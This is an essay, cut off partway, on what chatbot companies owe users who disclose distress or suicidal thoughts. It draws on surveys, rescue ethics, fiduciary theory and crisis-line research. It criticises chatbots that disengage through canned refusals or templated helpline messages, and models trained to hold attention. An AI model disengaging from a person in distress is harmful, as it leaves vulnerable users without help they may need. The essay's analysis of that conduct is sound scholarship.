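# What conversational AI owes users in distress: the positive duties of care

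## What distressed users tell chatbots, and how helping differs from not harming

Companies offer chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude as general assistants for tasks like drafting a letter or fixing code. Many people also tell these chatbots that they are lonely, cannot cope, or have thought about suicide. Hardly anyone disputes that a company must keep its chatbot from making things worse for these users. There is much less agreement about whether the company also owes them help, and what kind.

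### One disclosure and three replies

A woman might spend an evening reworking a job application with a chatbot. Around midnight she types that she is exhausted, that she feels like a burden to everyone around her, and that some nights she wishes she would just not wake up, but she doesn't ask for anything. A disclosure is a statement like hers, in which a user says they are distressed or suicidal.

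The chatbot can reply in three broad ways. Disengagement means refusing to discuss the distress, sending only a canned message, or ending the conversation. Referral means recommending a person or service outside the conversation, such as a friend, a doctor, or a crisis line, where trained people answer by phone, text or chat. Continued support means staying in the conversation and responding to the distress, with or without a referral. These categories can overlap in practice. A canned message with a helpline number contains a referral, but a chatbot that sends it and drops the subject has still disengaged, because it hasn't responded to anything the user wrote.

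A disclosure also differs from a request for harmful information, such as a question about means of self-harm, because a disclosure gives the chatbot nothing to refuse. When a message contains both, the chatbot can withhold the information and still respond to the person. OpenAI tests the two separately, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists one safety score for "self-harm/intent" and another for "self-harm/instructions".

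*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of which reply people want. It surveyed 202 US adults who had recent mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support. They were asked to rank six replies to a starker disclosure than the woman's, from someone who is thinking of suicide and partly wants to act. The favourite reply acknowledged the person and then showed standard crisis resources. Respondents were divided on connecting the user to a human at once, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last.

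The researchers then compared the average rank of the three replies that list resources or hand the person over with that of the three that keep talking. The difference can range from −3 to +3, and a positive score means respondents preferred resources or a handover. Respondents without suicidal thoughts in the past year averaged +1.30, those with such thoughts +0.54, and those with two or more markers of risk +0.07, close to indifference. The people referrals are mainly meant for therefore showed the weakest preference for them. All of these respondents already used AI for support and were ranking replies to a hypothetical message, so their preferences don't establish which replies keep people safe.

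Their reasons for turning to AI help explain the lukewarm scores. The most common reason, given by 62.4%, was not wanting to burden or worry someone. About half as many (30.7%) could not afford professional help. Most were already in therapy or on psychiatric medication. One in five feared the consequences of telling a professional, including a respondent caring for a husband with Alzheimer's, who had nobody to watch him if the respondent were hospitalized. A helpline number does not remove that obstacle. Varadarajan and colleagues also found no detectable link between a chatbot suggesting professional or crisis support and the user contacting a professional. However, users whose chatbot suggested a friend, relative or peer had about twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted. Whether the suggestion led to the contact cannot be established from a one-off survey, because people with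 friends to call may get that suggestion more often.

### Levels of suicidal thinking

Clinicians and researchers often grade suicidal thoughts with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a short set of questions that Kelly Posner and colleagues developed at Columbia University. It has five levels of thinking:

1. a wish to be dead or not to wake up;
2. thoughts of killing oneself, without particulars;
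3. thoughts that include a way of doing it, without any intention to act;
4. some intention to act, without a worked-out plan;
5. a plan, with the intention to carry it out.

The woman's message is at level one, passive ideation. Levels two and three are active ideation, and levels four and five add intent. In the short screening version, if the person answers "yes" to the second question, the interviewer asks the next three. A separate question covers past behaviour.

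The levels are a guide to urgency, but people do not always move through them in order. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 47.5% reported a passive wish to be dead in the past year, 37.1% reported active thoughts, and 51.5% reported at least one of the two. By subtraction, about 14% reported only the passive wish and 4% reported only active thoughts. A chatbot that took active thoughts seriously only after a user had expressed a passive wish to be dead would miss that last group.

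Most distress is not suicidal. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Belgian users and found that 77% of the students had talked about personal concerns and 58% about situations in their social lives. Suicide prevention came up once among the topics that the 276 members of the public added in their own words. Conversation records are consistent with this. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) collected chat histories and depressive symptom questionnaires from 766 volunteers. Even among those with moderate or worse symptoms, only 5.7% of conversations concerned mental health, compared with 3.1% for the rest. Those with moderate or worse symptoms did 14.2% of their chatting between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., when few human helpers are awake, compared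 with 9.7% for the rest.

Sehgal and colleagues also tried to predict from language alone who had those symptoms. Given one volunteer above the threshold and one below it, their best model correctly identified which was which 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A company is therefore unlikely to spot a depressed user from style. It has to rely on what the user chooses to say, which makes the reply to a disclosure especially important.

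### How many people

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the most cited estimate, that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025), and the Australian Psychological Society calculated that this amounts to 1.2 million people a week. By February 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The same rate would give about 1.35 million people a week, though the rate may have changed since the 2025 estimate.

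The count covers only the upper levels of the Columbia scale, so it leaves out the woman with the job application and others like her. It also relies on software to detect something rare, which can produce many false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the users who show signs of intent and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. If 150 of 100,000 users show such signs, the detector finds 135 of them and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so roughly seven of every eight flags are wrong. These error rates are invented, but OpenAI describes the same trade-off and warns that its estimates may change materially. A false alarm matters much more if it leads to a call to someone's family than if it leads to a kind sentence.

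The figure also does not show that chatbots cause suicidal thoughts. About 13.2 million US adults (5.2%) report serious thoughts of suicide, according to the official survey cited in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment*. ChatGPT has so many users that a large number of disclosures was always likely.

Estimates of the wider group, people who use chatbots for any kind of mental health support, vary far more. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 estimate of 13 to 17 million US adults, which now looks low. In the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), one in ten of the 5,119 adults surveyed in February 2026 said they used chatbots for emotional support. The US has more than 250 million adults, so that is at least 25 million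 people.

Young people report more use. In a national survey from November 2025, 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 (about 8.2 million people) had asked a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, according to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026). The share had been 13.1% a year earlier. Almost two-thirds of these users had told nobody about it, and some of them may have discussed their trouble only with the chatbot.

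Higher figures should be treated with caution. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, 2026) found that 35% of an online panel aged 18 to 49 used AI for mental health support at least weekly, but the panel was not nationally representative. *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support* (Bodner, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 surveys and similar sources and found estimates from 3% to 70% of AI users. Its own estimate is about 27%. But polls that verified who was answering averaged 19%, while those that did not averaged 36%, perhaps in part because bots fill in online questionnaires. The 19% average fits the Pew survey's figure of one US adult in ten, which is about one chatbot user in five because about half of US adults use chatbots.

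Estimates of how often users discuss mental health with chatbots depend as much on the definition as on the sample. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran one classifier over 620,699 ChatGPT conversations. They found that 0.21% involved a real, identifiable person explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, while 23 times as many, 4.90%, contained any mental health content. They point out that duties of care depend on whether anyone recognises an exchange as being about mental health, and they propose different safeguards for three tiers: crisis conversations, clinically framed ones, and broadly emotional ones. The woman's message is hard to sort because most of it describes ordinary tiredness, but one clause belongs in the crisis tier or just below it.

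### Negative and positive duties

A negative duty is a duty not to harm someone, while a positive duty is a duty to help someone, even if one did not cause their trouble. Philippa Foot, who made the distinction prominent in a 1967 essay, argued that negative duties are usually stronger, which is why a surgeon may not kill one healthy person for organs that would save five. Negative duties also appeal to companies because a company can satisfy them by doing nothing. A chatbot that stopped responding at every mention of sadness would never encourage anyone to self-harm, but it would not help distressed users either.

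Company tests reflect the difference between helping and not harming. The two self-harm scores in the OpenAI addendum measure whether the model avoided content OpenAI forbids, so a bare refusal to the woman's message would presumably pass. OpenAI also grades replies against a fuller description of desired behaviour, which includes guiding people towards crisis lines. That grade comes closer to measuring a positive duty, but such a duty is harder to define. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether particular replies were desirable, they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

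The duty of easy rescue is a positive duty that falls on anyone who can prevent a grave harm with little sacrifice. Other positive duties come from a role, such as a lifeguard's, or from a commitment that someone else relies on. Chatbot makers have made something like such a commitment. Anthropic says in its protocol on suicide and self-harm that it is committed to users' safety and wellbeing, but that Claude is not intended to provide therapy. OpenAI believes ChatGPT can offer "a supportive space for people to process what they're feeling". A company that makes such statements invites users to confide in its chatbot, so it can't easily claim to owe them only what it would owe a stranger.

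Failing to help is also harder to separate from harming than the definitions suggest. Kaveladze and colleagues argue that withholding support in a crisis may itself harm users who have nowhere else to go. They imagine a teenager who opens up for the first time, receives a templated helpline message and is discouraged from trying again. If she ends up worse off than if she had never written, the reply has harmed her and the company has breached a negative duty. If she is only worse off than a better reply would have left her, the company has failed to help. The teenager is an illustration, not a finding, and several of the paper's authors have worked for Microsoft, which makes its own chatbot. Still, it follows from their argument that disengaging is not automatically the safe choice.

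### Who owes the help

The duty could fall on the model or on the company behind it. Giving the model a duty means treating it as a moral agent, something that can act for moral reasons and answer for its failures, and philosophers disagree about whether any AI system qualifies. The argument that the company has a duty doesn't depend on settling that question. Its staff decide how the model learns to respond when a user discloses distress, which messages appear automatically, and whether a human is ever told. If the model is a tool, the company is responsible for its replies. If the model is a moral agent, the company still owes users a competent one, just as a lifeguard's employer owes swimmers a competent lifeguard whatever the lifeguard personally owes them.

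The company still differs from a human bystander in one way. A duty to help a particular person normally depends on somebody knowing she needs it, and no employee may ever read the woman's message. The company knows only that more than a million such conversations, or more serious ones, take place each week, and that its software can flag some of them. That seems enough to oblige it to prepare a good reply in advance. It is less clear whether that also obliges the company to act outside the conversation, given how many of the flags would be wrong.

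Nine cases help settle how a chatbot should reply. The drowning child thought experiment tests when an easy rescue becomes a duty. Crisis-line calls, caring letters and a song about a helpline provide evidence on what human contact and public messages can achieve. Disputes over refusals, an audit of seventeen chatbots' replies after a user declined a referral, and studies of long supportive conversations test the three replies in chatbots themselves. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature concerns whether to involve another person, and California's chatbot law and the lawsuits around it concern how much help a state can compel.

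## The drowning child: when an easy rescue becomes a duty

In November 1971, the philosopher Peter Singer was writing about East Bengal, where poverty, a cyclone and civil war had turned at least nine million people into refugees. He argued that people in rich countries had a duty to send money, using the example of a passer-by who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond. Nearly everyone agrees that the passer-by ought to wade in, even though it will muddy his clothes. Singer published the essay in 1972, and Giving What We Can reprints it in full as *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*.

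Singer offers two principles that would explain the verdict. Under the stronger one, people ought to prevent something bad whenever they can do so without sacrificing "anything of comparable moral importance". The weaker one covers only very bad things, and only when preventing them requires no morally significant sacrifice. The principles differ when a rescue involves a serious sacrifice. If saving the child meant losing a finger, only the stronger principle would require it, because a finger is morally significant but matters less than a life.

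T. M. Scanlon's Rescue Principle, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), falls somewhere in between. It requires us to prevent something very bad, or to relieve someone's dire plight, when we can do so by making only "a slight (or even moderate) sacrifice". Scanlon also counts what the rescuer has given up in earlier rescues, so the demands don't grow without limit.

*Quarantine, isolation and the duty of easy rescue in public health* (Giubilini, Douglas and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two ways to judge a rescuer's sacrifice. Singer's stronger principle compares the sacrifice with the harm prevented, while an absolute version such as Scanlon's looks at the size of the sacrifice itself. During the Ebola outbreak of 2014–15, some West African families lost their livelihoods in quarantine. Their loss was small compared with the harm of an epidemic, but it was still a large sacrifice. A careful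 chatbot reply is an easy rescue by either standard, since it costs the company very little and a life may be at stake. The choice of principle matters for more expensive measures, such as paying staff to phone users.

### Why an easy rescue leaves no latitude

Immanuel Kant held that everyone has a duty to help others according to their means, without hoping for a return. He set no definite limit on this duty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics*. Philosophers call such a duty imperfect because it prescribes an aim but lets people choose how, when and for whom they pursue it. *The All-Stakeholders-Considered Case for Corporate Beneficence*, which applies the idea to companies, quotes the philosopher Thomas Hill's summary: "Sometimes promote the happiness of others." Under such a duty, someone who gives to a hospice one year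 and spends the next looking after her own children has done nothing wrong.

The passer-by at the pond has no such choice. If he leaves the child and sends a cheque to a hospice instead, he has failed in his duty, however large the cheque. People need latitude because nobody can help everyone, and because a duty to help at every opportunity would leave them no life of their own. Neither reason applies when there is one child to save and the rescuer would only get his clothes dirty. Postponing the rescue also amounts to refusing it. *Distributive justice and beneficence* therefore treats rescue as a perfect duty that all agents have, and allows discretion over how and when to help only under the imperfect duty.

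Some philosophers deny that strangers have a duty to perform even an easy rescue. Bernard Gert argued that morality forbids harming people and only encourages helping them, except for those whose role requires it. But Murphy (2020) observes in *Help and beneficence* that views which limit the duty to special relationships have trouble with emergencies. *Addressing Incidental Findings in Neuroimaging Studies* cites an example from Jeremy Bentham that illustrates the problem. A drunken man has fallen face down in a puddle and will suffocate unless somebody lifts his head a little to one side. Nearly everyone thinks a stranger who leaves him there is doing wrong, not just being ungenerous.

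Under this distinction, a chatbot company may choose whether to fund a suicide-prevention charity, and which one, but it may not substitute the donation for a decent reply to a user who has just disclosed that she is in danger. Everyday stress and loneliness, which make up far more of what users disclose, fall mostly under the imperfect duty, so the company has real discretion over how much its product does about them.

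### Five conditions and a message at 2 a.m.

The pond is a poor guide to a chat window in one respect, because everything about it is certain. The child is drowning, and wading in will work. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, in their textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, set out conditions that also apply to murkier cases. They hold that a person has a specific obligation to help another when:

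1. the other person faces a grave risk to life, health or another basic interest;
2. help is needed to prevent the loss, whether from one helper or several together;
3. the help is likely to work;
4. the cost to the helper is small;
5. the expected benefits outweigh the harms.

Strictly speaking, Beauchamp and Childress weigh the benefit of helping only against the burdens on the helper. For a chatbot, the comparison also has to include harm to the user, because a bad reply can hurt her.

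Suppose the woman with the job application writes again at 2 a.m. and says she has been thinking of killing herself. The risk is grave because she could die, but nobody can tell from one message how probable that is, and most people who think about suicide never attempt it. Giubilini and colleagues give the usual way of handling such uncertainty, which is to multiply the size of a harm by its probability. A one in 1,000 chance that she will die is ample reason to answer her with care, but a weak reason to send police to her door.

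Whether she needs the chatbot's help depends on who else she can turn to. At 2 a.m. her friends are probably asleep. A crisis line may be open, but she may not call if she doesn't want to burden anyone, which was the most common reason for turning to AI in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues. The company rarely knows which users have somebody to call, but it can be confident that some do not, because almost two-thirds of the young people in RAND's survey who asked chatbots for emotional advice had told nobody about it.

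The hardest condition to meet is that the rescue is likely to succeed. Singer admits that distance can matter in one way, because someone nearby may be better placed to judge what a person needs. The company is about as distant as a helper can be. It can't see the woman's face and may not know which country she is in. No one knows in advance that a given reply will keep her alive, either. Trials and audits are needed to find out whether it helps to listen, recommend a crisis line or keep in touch over months, and the answer may differ for each.

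Taken literally, though, "likely to work" is too strict a condition. *Why genomics researchers are sometimes morally required to hunt for secondary findings* describes a person on a bridge who sees somebody floundering in a fast river. A life preserver hangs nearby. Throwing it may fail, but the person should surely throw it even at odds of one in ten, because doing so requires no sacrifice and a life depends on it. The less sacrifice an attempt requires and the less damage it can do, the lower the chance of success needed to justify it. The company therefore needs reason to believe that a reply improves the woman's chances compared with the other replies it could send.

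A thoughtful reply costs almost nothing extra, because the chatbot will answer anyway and a canned reply takes nearly as much computing. Preparing good answers costs more, since the company has to pay clinicians and test its models, and it may expose itself to lawsuits. How much a rescuer must sacrifice is disputed. In *Rescuing the duty to rescue*, Rulli and Millum (2014) describe a man who can save a child on a railway line only by pushing his expensive sports car in front of the train. Many people think he must do it. Psychiatrists also have a duty to warn people threatened by a dangerous patient, even though a clinician who breaks confidentiality can face legal penalties. Of the conditions for a duty to rescue, "small cost" is therefore the one a rich company can least plausibly use to excuse itself.

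The remaining condition is the balance of benefits and harms. Even a kind, attentive paragraph, which seems to have little downside, could keep the woman typing until four when she might have woken her sister. A helpline number could lead her to a trained listener, or convince her that even a machine is turning her away. Like need and likely success, this condition depends on evidence about what happens to people after different replies, which the drowning child thought experiment can't supply.

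### The same reply a million times a week

Singer's argument alarmed many readers because opportunities for easy rescue are so common. Rulli and Millum give the example of researchers in sub-Saharan Africa who see symptoms of cerebral malaria in a participant in an unrelated study. Giving the participant an antimalarial drug costs little and meets a critical need, so the duty of easy rescue seems to require it. But the same drug would also help people nearby who aren't in the study, and researchers who never meet a patient could send money for it. A person who performed every such rescue would soon give up a great deal, even though each one required little. Scanlon's allowance for earlier sacrifices is one way to limit the duty. Another comes from Liam Murphy, who argued that each person owes only what would be their fair share if everybody did their part.

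A company answering disclosures can bear this duty more easily than those researchers can. Its main expense is preparing the model, and the same preparation serves every user, so the cost per rescue falls as rescues increase. A company also has no private life for the duty to disrupt, and it can spread costs across its customers and shareholders, as taxpayers share the cost of a fire brigade in Rulli and Millum's example.

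Help is harder to provide when it requires people. OpenAI's estimate implied that about 1.2 million users a week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Spending ten minutes of staff time on each of them would take 200,000 hours a week, or about 5,700 people working 35 hours each. One of the largest technology companies might be able to afford that, but it could ruin a small one. Rulli and Millum propose limiting an institution's duty to cost-effective rescues, out of fairness to the other people with a claim on the same resources. They mainly have governments in mind, though, and a company's shareholders have a less sympathetic competing claim than other patients do.

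Scale also changes what counts as a worthwhile effect. Suppose, to use an invented rate, that one reply in 10,000 averted a suicide attempt. Across 1.2 million users a week, that would avert 120 attempts. No crisis worker could notice an effect that small in a career, and an ordinary trial would miss it too. If one user in 1,000 would otherwise make an attempt during the follow-up period, a trial would need about 1.6 million people in each of two groups, by the standard formula, for a good chance of detecting the difference. A company with OpenAI's traffic sees that many such users in under three weeks, provided none of them come back. Because hardly anybody else could run the study, the company has a duty to find out what effect its replies have, in addition to its duty to reply.

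Errors multiply in the same way. If one reply in 10,000 instead tipped someone towards an attempt, that would also be 120 people a week, and if one user in 100 received a tactless reply, that would be 12,000. These mistakes are also correlated. A tired volunteer's mistakes on a crisis line affect a few callers, whereas a flaw in a model affects everybody who writes something similar, and an update can introduce it overnight.

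Negative duties are usually stronger than positive ones, so a company can't excuse 60 attempts that its replies provoked by pointing to 120 that they averted. Doctors may prescribe a drug that harms a few patients if each patient's own prospects are better with the drug than without it. The same reasoning could give a company a partial defense of a reply, but the company would have to show that the reply improves the prospects of the people most at risk, not just those of the average user.

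It is less clear whether the company must look for people in danger. *Why genomics researchers are sometimes morally required to hunt for secondary findings* argues that a duty of rescue can include a duty to look. *Addressing Incidental Findings in Neuroimaging Studies* disputes that the idea of easy rescue is useful for researchers who scan the brains of whole populations, because an unexpected finding is seldom easy to act on. The woman has told the chatbot directly, so responding to her requires no search. But searching every conversation for hints would resemble the brain scans, with many false alarms for each person in danger.

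### Having begun to help

A passer-by who has waded in and taken hold of the child must not let go halfway to the bank to keep an appointment. His duty is stronger now than it was on the path, for at least two reasons. Other people who might have helped saw him go in and walked on, and the child has let go of a branch to cling to him. If he lets go now, he may leave the child worse off than if he had never come, which would breach the negative duty not to harm as well as the duty to rescue.

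Both reasons can apply to a conversation. A user who spends forty minutes telling a chatbot about her suicidal thoughts may have decided not to call anyone because the chatbot was answering. If it then switches to a canned message or closes the chat, she loses that listener and perhaps the time when she would have looked for another. The same message in reply to her first line would have harmed her less. So the duty not to abandon a user grows with how much she has relied on the conversation.

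An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine argues that a rescue isn't over until the child is in safe hands. Its example is the young football players rescued from a flooded cave in Thailand. Some were stateless, and sending them out of the country would have been like throwing the child back into the pond. When one person can't provide safe hands alone, the essay describes a "corporate duty of rescue", which people have to carry out together. By this standard, a chatbot that gives a user a helpline number has offered her safe hands, but she reaches them only if somebody answers and she stays on the line. The chatbot can remain in the conversation while she decides whether to call.

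The duty not to abandon a user still allows a conversation to end. A rescuer who is making things worse should stop, and if long conversations turned out to deepen a user's despair, the company would owe her a careful ending. But a company could avoid this duty altogether by making its chatbot disengage at the first mention of distress. The duty of easy rescue therefore matters even for a company that makes no promises, because it applies to the first reply.

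### The rival basis: relationship and trust

Strangers have a duty to rescue one another, but the law has been reluctant to enforce it. As Weinrib (1980) wrote in *The Case for a Duty to Rescue*, common-law countries recognise no such duty unless the two people have a special relationship. Two papers from 2026 argue that chatbot companies have a demanding relationship with their users. Both start from the idea of a fiduciary, someone such as a trustee, lawyer or doctor who holds power over another person's interests and must use it for that person's benefit.

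Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, begins with three facts: the developer controls how the assistant behaves and can change it at will, users can't inspect or check those choices, and over weeks and months they come to rely on them. These facts alone don't make the developer a fiduciary, because employers also control much that matters to their employees without being fiduciaries. For Lange, a fiduciary must also undertake, expressly or by implication, to act in the other person's interest. A developer does this by designing a system that presents itself as attentive and concerned, and in Lange's view a disclaimer in the terms of service doesn't undo it. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, draws a similar conclusion from the chatbot's humanlike manner, arguing that a company that designs a product to act like a trusted adviser takes on an adviser's responsibilities.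 Erickson presents this as a proposal for law and design, since chatbots currently have no fiduciary duty to anyone.

Lange derives four duties from the relationship, and each bears on distress:

- Loyalty forbids the developer to put its own interests above the user's. A woman who is still typing at 4 a.m. is good for a company's usage figures, so a company that trains its model to hold attention has a conflict of interest. Lange counts this as a breach even if no user comes to harm.
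- Care includes an obligation to find out. Somebody reading her own chats one evening at a time can't see a slow decline, while the developer could see the pattern across many users.
- Candour rules out expressing commitments that the developer won't keep. A chatbot shouldn't promise to be there always if the company may retire it in the spring.
- Good faith limits changes that the developer makes to an assistant because of its own view of what is good for users, even when that view is correct.

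The fiduciary account covers some cases that the duty to rescue does not. It applies to the woman's first message, about exhaustion and feeling like a burden, which may not be an emergency, and it explains why the company should care how she is next month. But it offers less to a newcomer. Lange's threshold depends on what the system is for, how much it invites people to disclose and how long they use it. Someone who opens a chatbot for the first time at 2 a.m. has hardly any history with it, so their claim to care rests on the duty to rescue.

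Basing the duty on trust also invites an objection that basing it on rescue avoids. Critics of earlier proposals to treat digital platforms as fiduciaries, among them Lina Khan and David Pozen, doubted that a company could serve its users loyally while its business depended on exploiting their attention. Lange answers by narrowing the proposal to assistants that people use over long periods. He also borrows a rule from fiduciary law that a company must eliminate a conflict of interest if it can, neutralise it if it can't, and stop the activity if it can do neither. Few companies would welcome having to stop, but one that rejected the whole theory would still have to answer Singer's argument for a duty to rescue.

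### Can a machine care, and does it matter?

One worry about continued support is that it deceives a vulnerable person. On most views, a chatbot that writes "I'm so sorry you're carrying this" feels no sorrow, so it may seem to be only pretending to care.

A life preserver can save a swimmer without feeling anything, and a passer-by who wades in while complaining about his shoes has still done what he had to do. Kant went further and denied that kindness from feeling alone has moral worth; he thought moral worth came from acting from duty. In any case, the duty here belongs to the company. Erickson answers the complaint that a chatbot is only a tool by pointing to the firms that design and deploy it. Voinea, Register and colleagues, in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, treat chatbots as a kind of fictional character but still hold companies responsible when use leads to harm, because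 the companies keep some control over the chatbots and can monitor how people use them.

The worry does have some force against one kind of help. A rope works whatever the swimmer believes about it, but being listened to may help partly because the user believes that somebody cares. If the benefit depends on that belief and the belief is false, the benefit rests on a deception and could disappear when the user stops believing. A company can reduce this danger by having its chatbot offer help that doesn't depend on the belief, such as asking a question that helps the user say what is wrong, or helping her write a message to her sister. The chatbot should also answer truthfully if she asks whether it cares. Only studies of users can show how much comfort remains after a truthful answer.

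### Help that nobody asked for

The woman asked for nothing in her first message, and a person who writes about suicide may say outright that she wants no hotline and no fuss. Pressing help on either of them can seem paternalistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines paternalism as intentionally overriding someone's known preferences to benefit or protect them. But much of what a chatbot could do to help doesn't override any known preference. A user can ignore a question about how long she has felt this way, and mentioning a crisis line once to someone who hasn't objected leaves her as free as before.

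Paternalism begins when the chatbot keeps returning to the hotline after she has refused it, and becomes serious when the company contacts someone without her consent. Philosophers disagree about whether this can ever be right, but the encyclopedia lists minimum conditions on which nearly all of them insist. The harm must be substantial and preventable, the action must have a strong likelihood of preventing it, and the benefits must outweigh the risks. These conditions resemble Beauchamp and Childress's list, but set a stricter standard for success. The encyclopedia adds that the helper must choose the option that restricts the person's autonomy least. For the woman at 2 a.m., this means the company can't justify calling her family while a conversation might still do as well.

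*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) usefully distinguishes assistance from unjustified paternalism. Assistance makes people better able to pursue the plans and projects that matter to them. For the survey respondent whose husband had Alzheimer's disease, help that began by working out who could sit with him would serve the respondent's own plans. A call that ended in a hospital stay might keep the respondent alive but wreck what they most wanted to protect.

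An informed and competent person's choices are usually the best evidence of what they value. The encyclopedia makes this point against public policy arguments that appeal to what people want underneath. It also bears on the claim that a suicidal person doesn't really want to die, so any rescue gives them what they want, though a crisis can impair competence and many suicidal people are torn. The fact that the woman told the chatbot at all is some evidence that she wants a response, but no evidence of which response she wants.

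Erickson's proposal is similarly cautious. A fiduciary chatbot would share nothing with third parties without the user's explicit permission, except in extraordinary circumstances. Imminent danger to life is a natural exception, but a company that relied on software with many false alarms to identify it would mostly be sharing information, without permission, about users who were in no such danger.

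### What the company sells, and who else could help

A software company might answer that it sells help with letters and code. Adam Smith said we should expect our dinner from the baker's self-interest, not his benevolence, and Milton Friedman argued that a company's business is to make money for its owners. Roles do affect duties. Rulli and Millum note that a lifeguard has a heavier duty than other people towards swimmers, but the same duty as anyone else towards people in a burning building. A company that offers a general assistant has not taken on the duties of a clinic, so its users can't demand a course of therapy.

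But the lifeguard still has the ordinary duty of easy rescue wherever he is. A baker has to call an ambulance if a customer collapses in his shop, even though his job is only to sell bread. The analogy understates what the companies owe, because their products will talk about anything and some of the companies invite users to talk about feelings. A bank whose chatbot handles only card payments could reasonably do less, but it would still owe a customer who disclosed suicidal thoughts a humane reply and a way to reach someone.

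Singer thought it absurd that a passer-by should be less obliged to save the child because other people are standing round the pond doing nothing. But he allowed that what others have already done, or will predictably do, is relevant. If a trained lifeguard is already in the water, the passer-by should stay out of the way. *The Extension and Limits of the Duty to Rescue* similarly distinguishes help that would be sufficient from help that is also necessary, and suggests that some people have more of a duty to step in than others.

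Crisis lines and doctors are more like the lifeguard than the idle crowd, which is a good reason for a chatbot to recommend them. But they can help only if the user reaches them. For a user who will call tonight, a clear referral may be all she needs from the company. A user who can't afford treatment, or who has tried the line and hung up, has no helper yet except the chatbot she is talking to.

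## Crisis line calls: what trained helpers do and what it achieves

When a chatbot recommends a crisis line, the help the user gets depends on the person who answers. In the United States, that is usually someone at the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, a network of more than 200 local centres. It was called the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline until July 2022, when 988 replaced its ten-digit number. Researchers have listened in on thousands of calls to this network and its predecessor, so crisis lines offer some of the best evidence of what a conversation with a suicidal stranger can achieve.

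### Making contact and asking directly

Suppose the woman with the job application calls 988 at 2 a.m. instead of typing. The person who answers is probably not a therapist. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2016), in *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, studied 132 helpers at eight centres; 57 were volunteers and only 20 were licensed clinicians. The helper first lets her talk and shows that they are listening, then asks outright whether she is thinking of killing herself. Her remark about not waking up could mean she is worn out or in danger, and asking is the quickest way to find out.

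Helpers have often failed to ask callers about suicide. In a 2007 study by Brian Mishara and colleagues, researchers silently monitored 1,431 crisis calls to the Lifeline's predecessor, listening live without taking part and rating what they heard. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020), a review of 33 studies, reports that in about half of these calls the helper never asked about suicidal thoughts. Nearly one call in six fell below minimum standards, for example because the helper showed no empathy or respect. In four calls a helper told the caller to go ahead with suicide, and in two the researchers had to start an emergency rescue themselves. Callers' moods improved more when the helper was supportive and made good contact.

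Practice still appeared to vary in a later study that monitored 241 calls to ten California hotlines in 2014. Helpers at Lifeline centres asked about current suicidal thoughts in 77% of calls, compared with 52% at other centres. At least one hotline put no callers on hold, while another put callers on hold in 26% of calls.

Some people avoid asking about suicide because they fear it will put the idea into somebody's head. Madelyn Gould, a Columbia University epidemiologist who has led much of the research on the Lifeline, tested this with colleagues in a trial published in 2005. They surveyed 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State twice, two days apart. The first survey included questions about suicide only for a randomly chosen group. In the second, 4.7% of that group and 3.9% of the others reported suicidal thoughts since the first, a difference small enough to be due to chance.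 Depressed students who had answered the questions seemed, if anything, less distressed than those who had not.

Dazzi and colleagues (2014) reviewed 13 studies of adults and adolescents, and none found a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts after people were asked about them. The studies used questionnaires and interviews, so they don't show how people react when a chatbot asks. But a company that trains its chatbot to avoid the question for fear of planting the idea has little evidence to support that fear.

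If the woman says yes, the helper has to judge how soon she might act. The National Suicide Prevention Lifeline's *Lifeline Policy for Helping Callers at Imminent Risk of Suicide* (2016) explains that the network approved rules for this in January 2008, after two federally funded evaluations of its centres. Under these rules, risk is imminent when the helper believes the caller would probably seriously harm herself if nobody acted. The helper may conclude this if the caller wants to die, intends to, and is capable of carrying it out. A wish to die isn't enough alone, because many callers have one. If either intent or capability is missing, the helper gives more weight to whatever protects the caller, such as people she is close to. In 2016, Gould and colleagues knew of no study that had tested how well these factors identify people in immediate danger, so the rules guide a helper's judgement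 but don't make it a reliable prediction.

### Reasons for living and reasons for dying

Most suicidal callers are torn between wanting to die and wanting to live. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, interviewed 437 suicidal callers after their calls. Looking back, 17% said they had definitely wanted to die, 12% said they had definitely wanted to live, and the rest had been somewhere in between. A helper can therefore ask a caller both what makes them want to die and what has kept them alive so far. A caller who hears only the case for living may conclude that the helper hasn't understood them.

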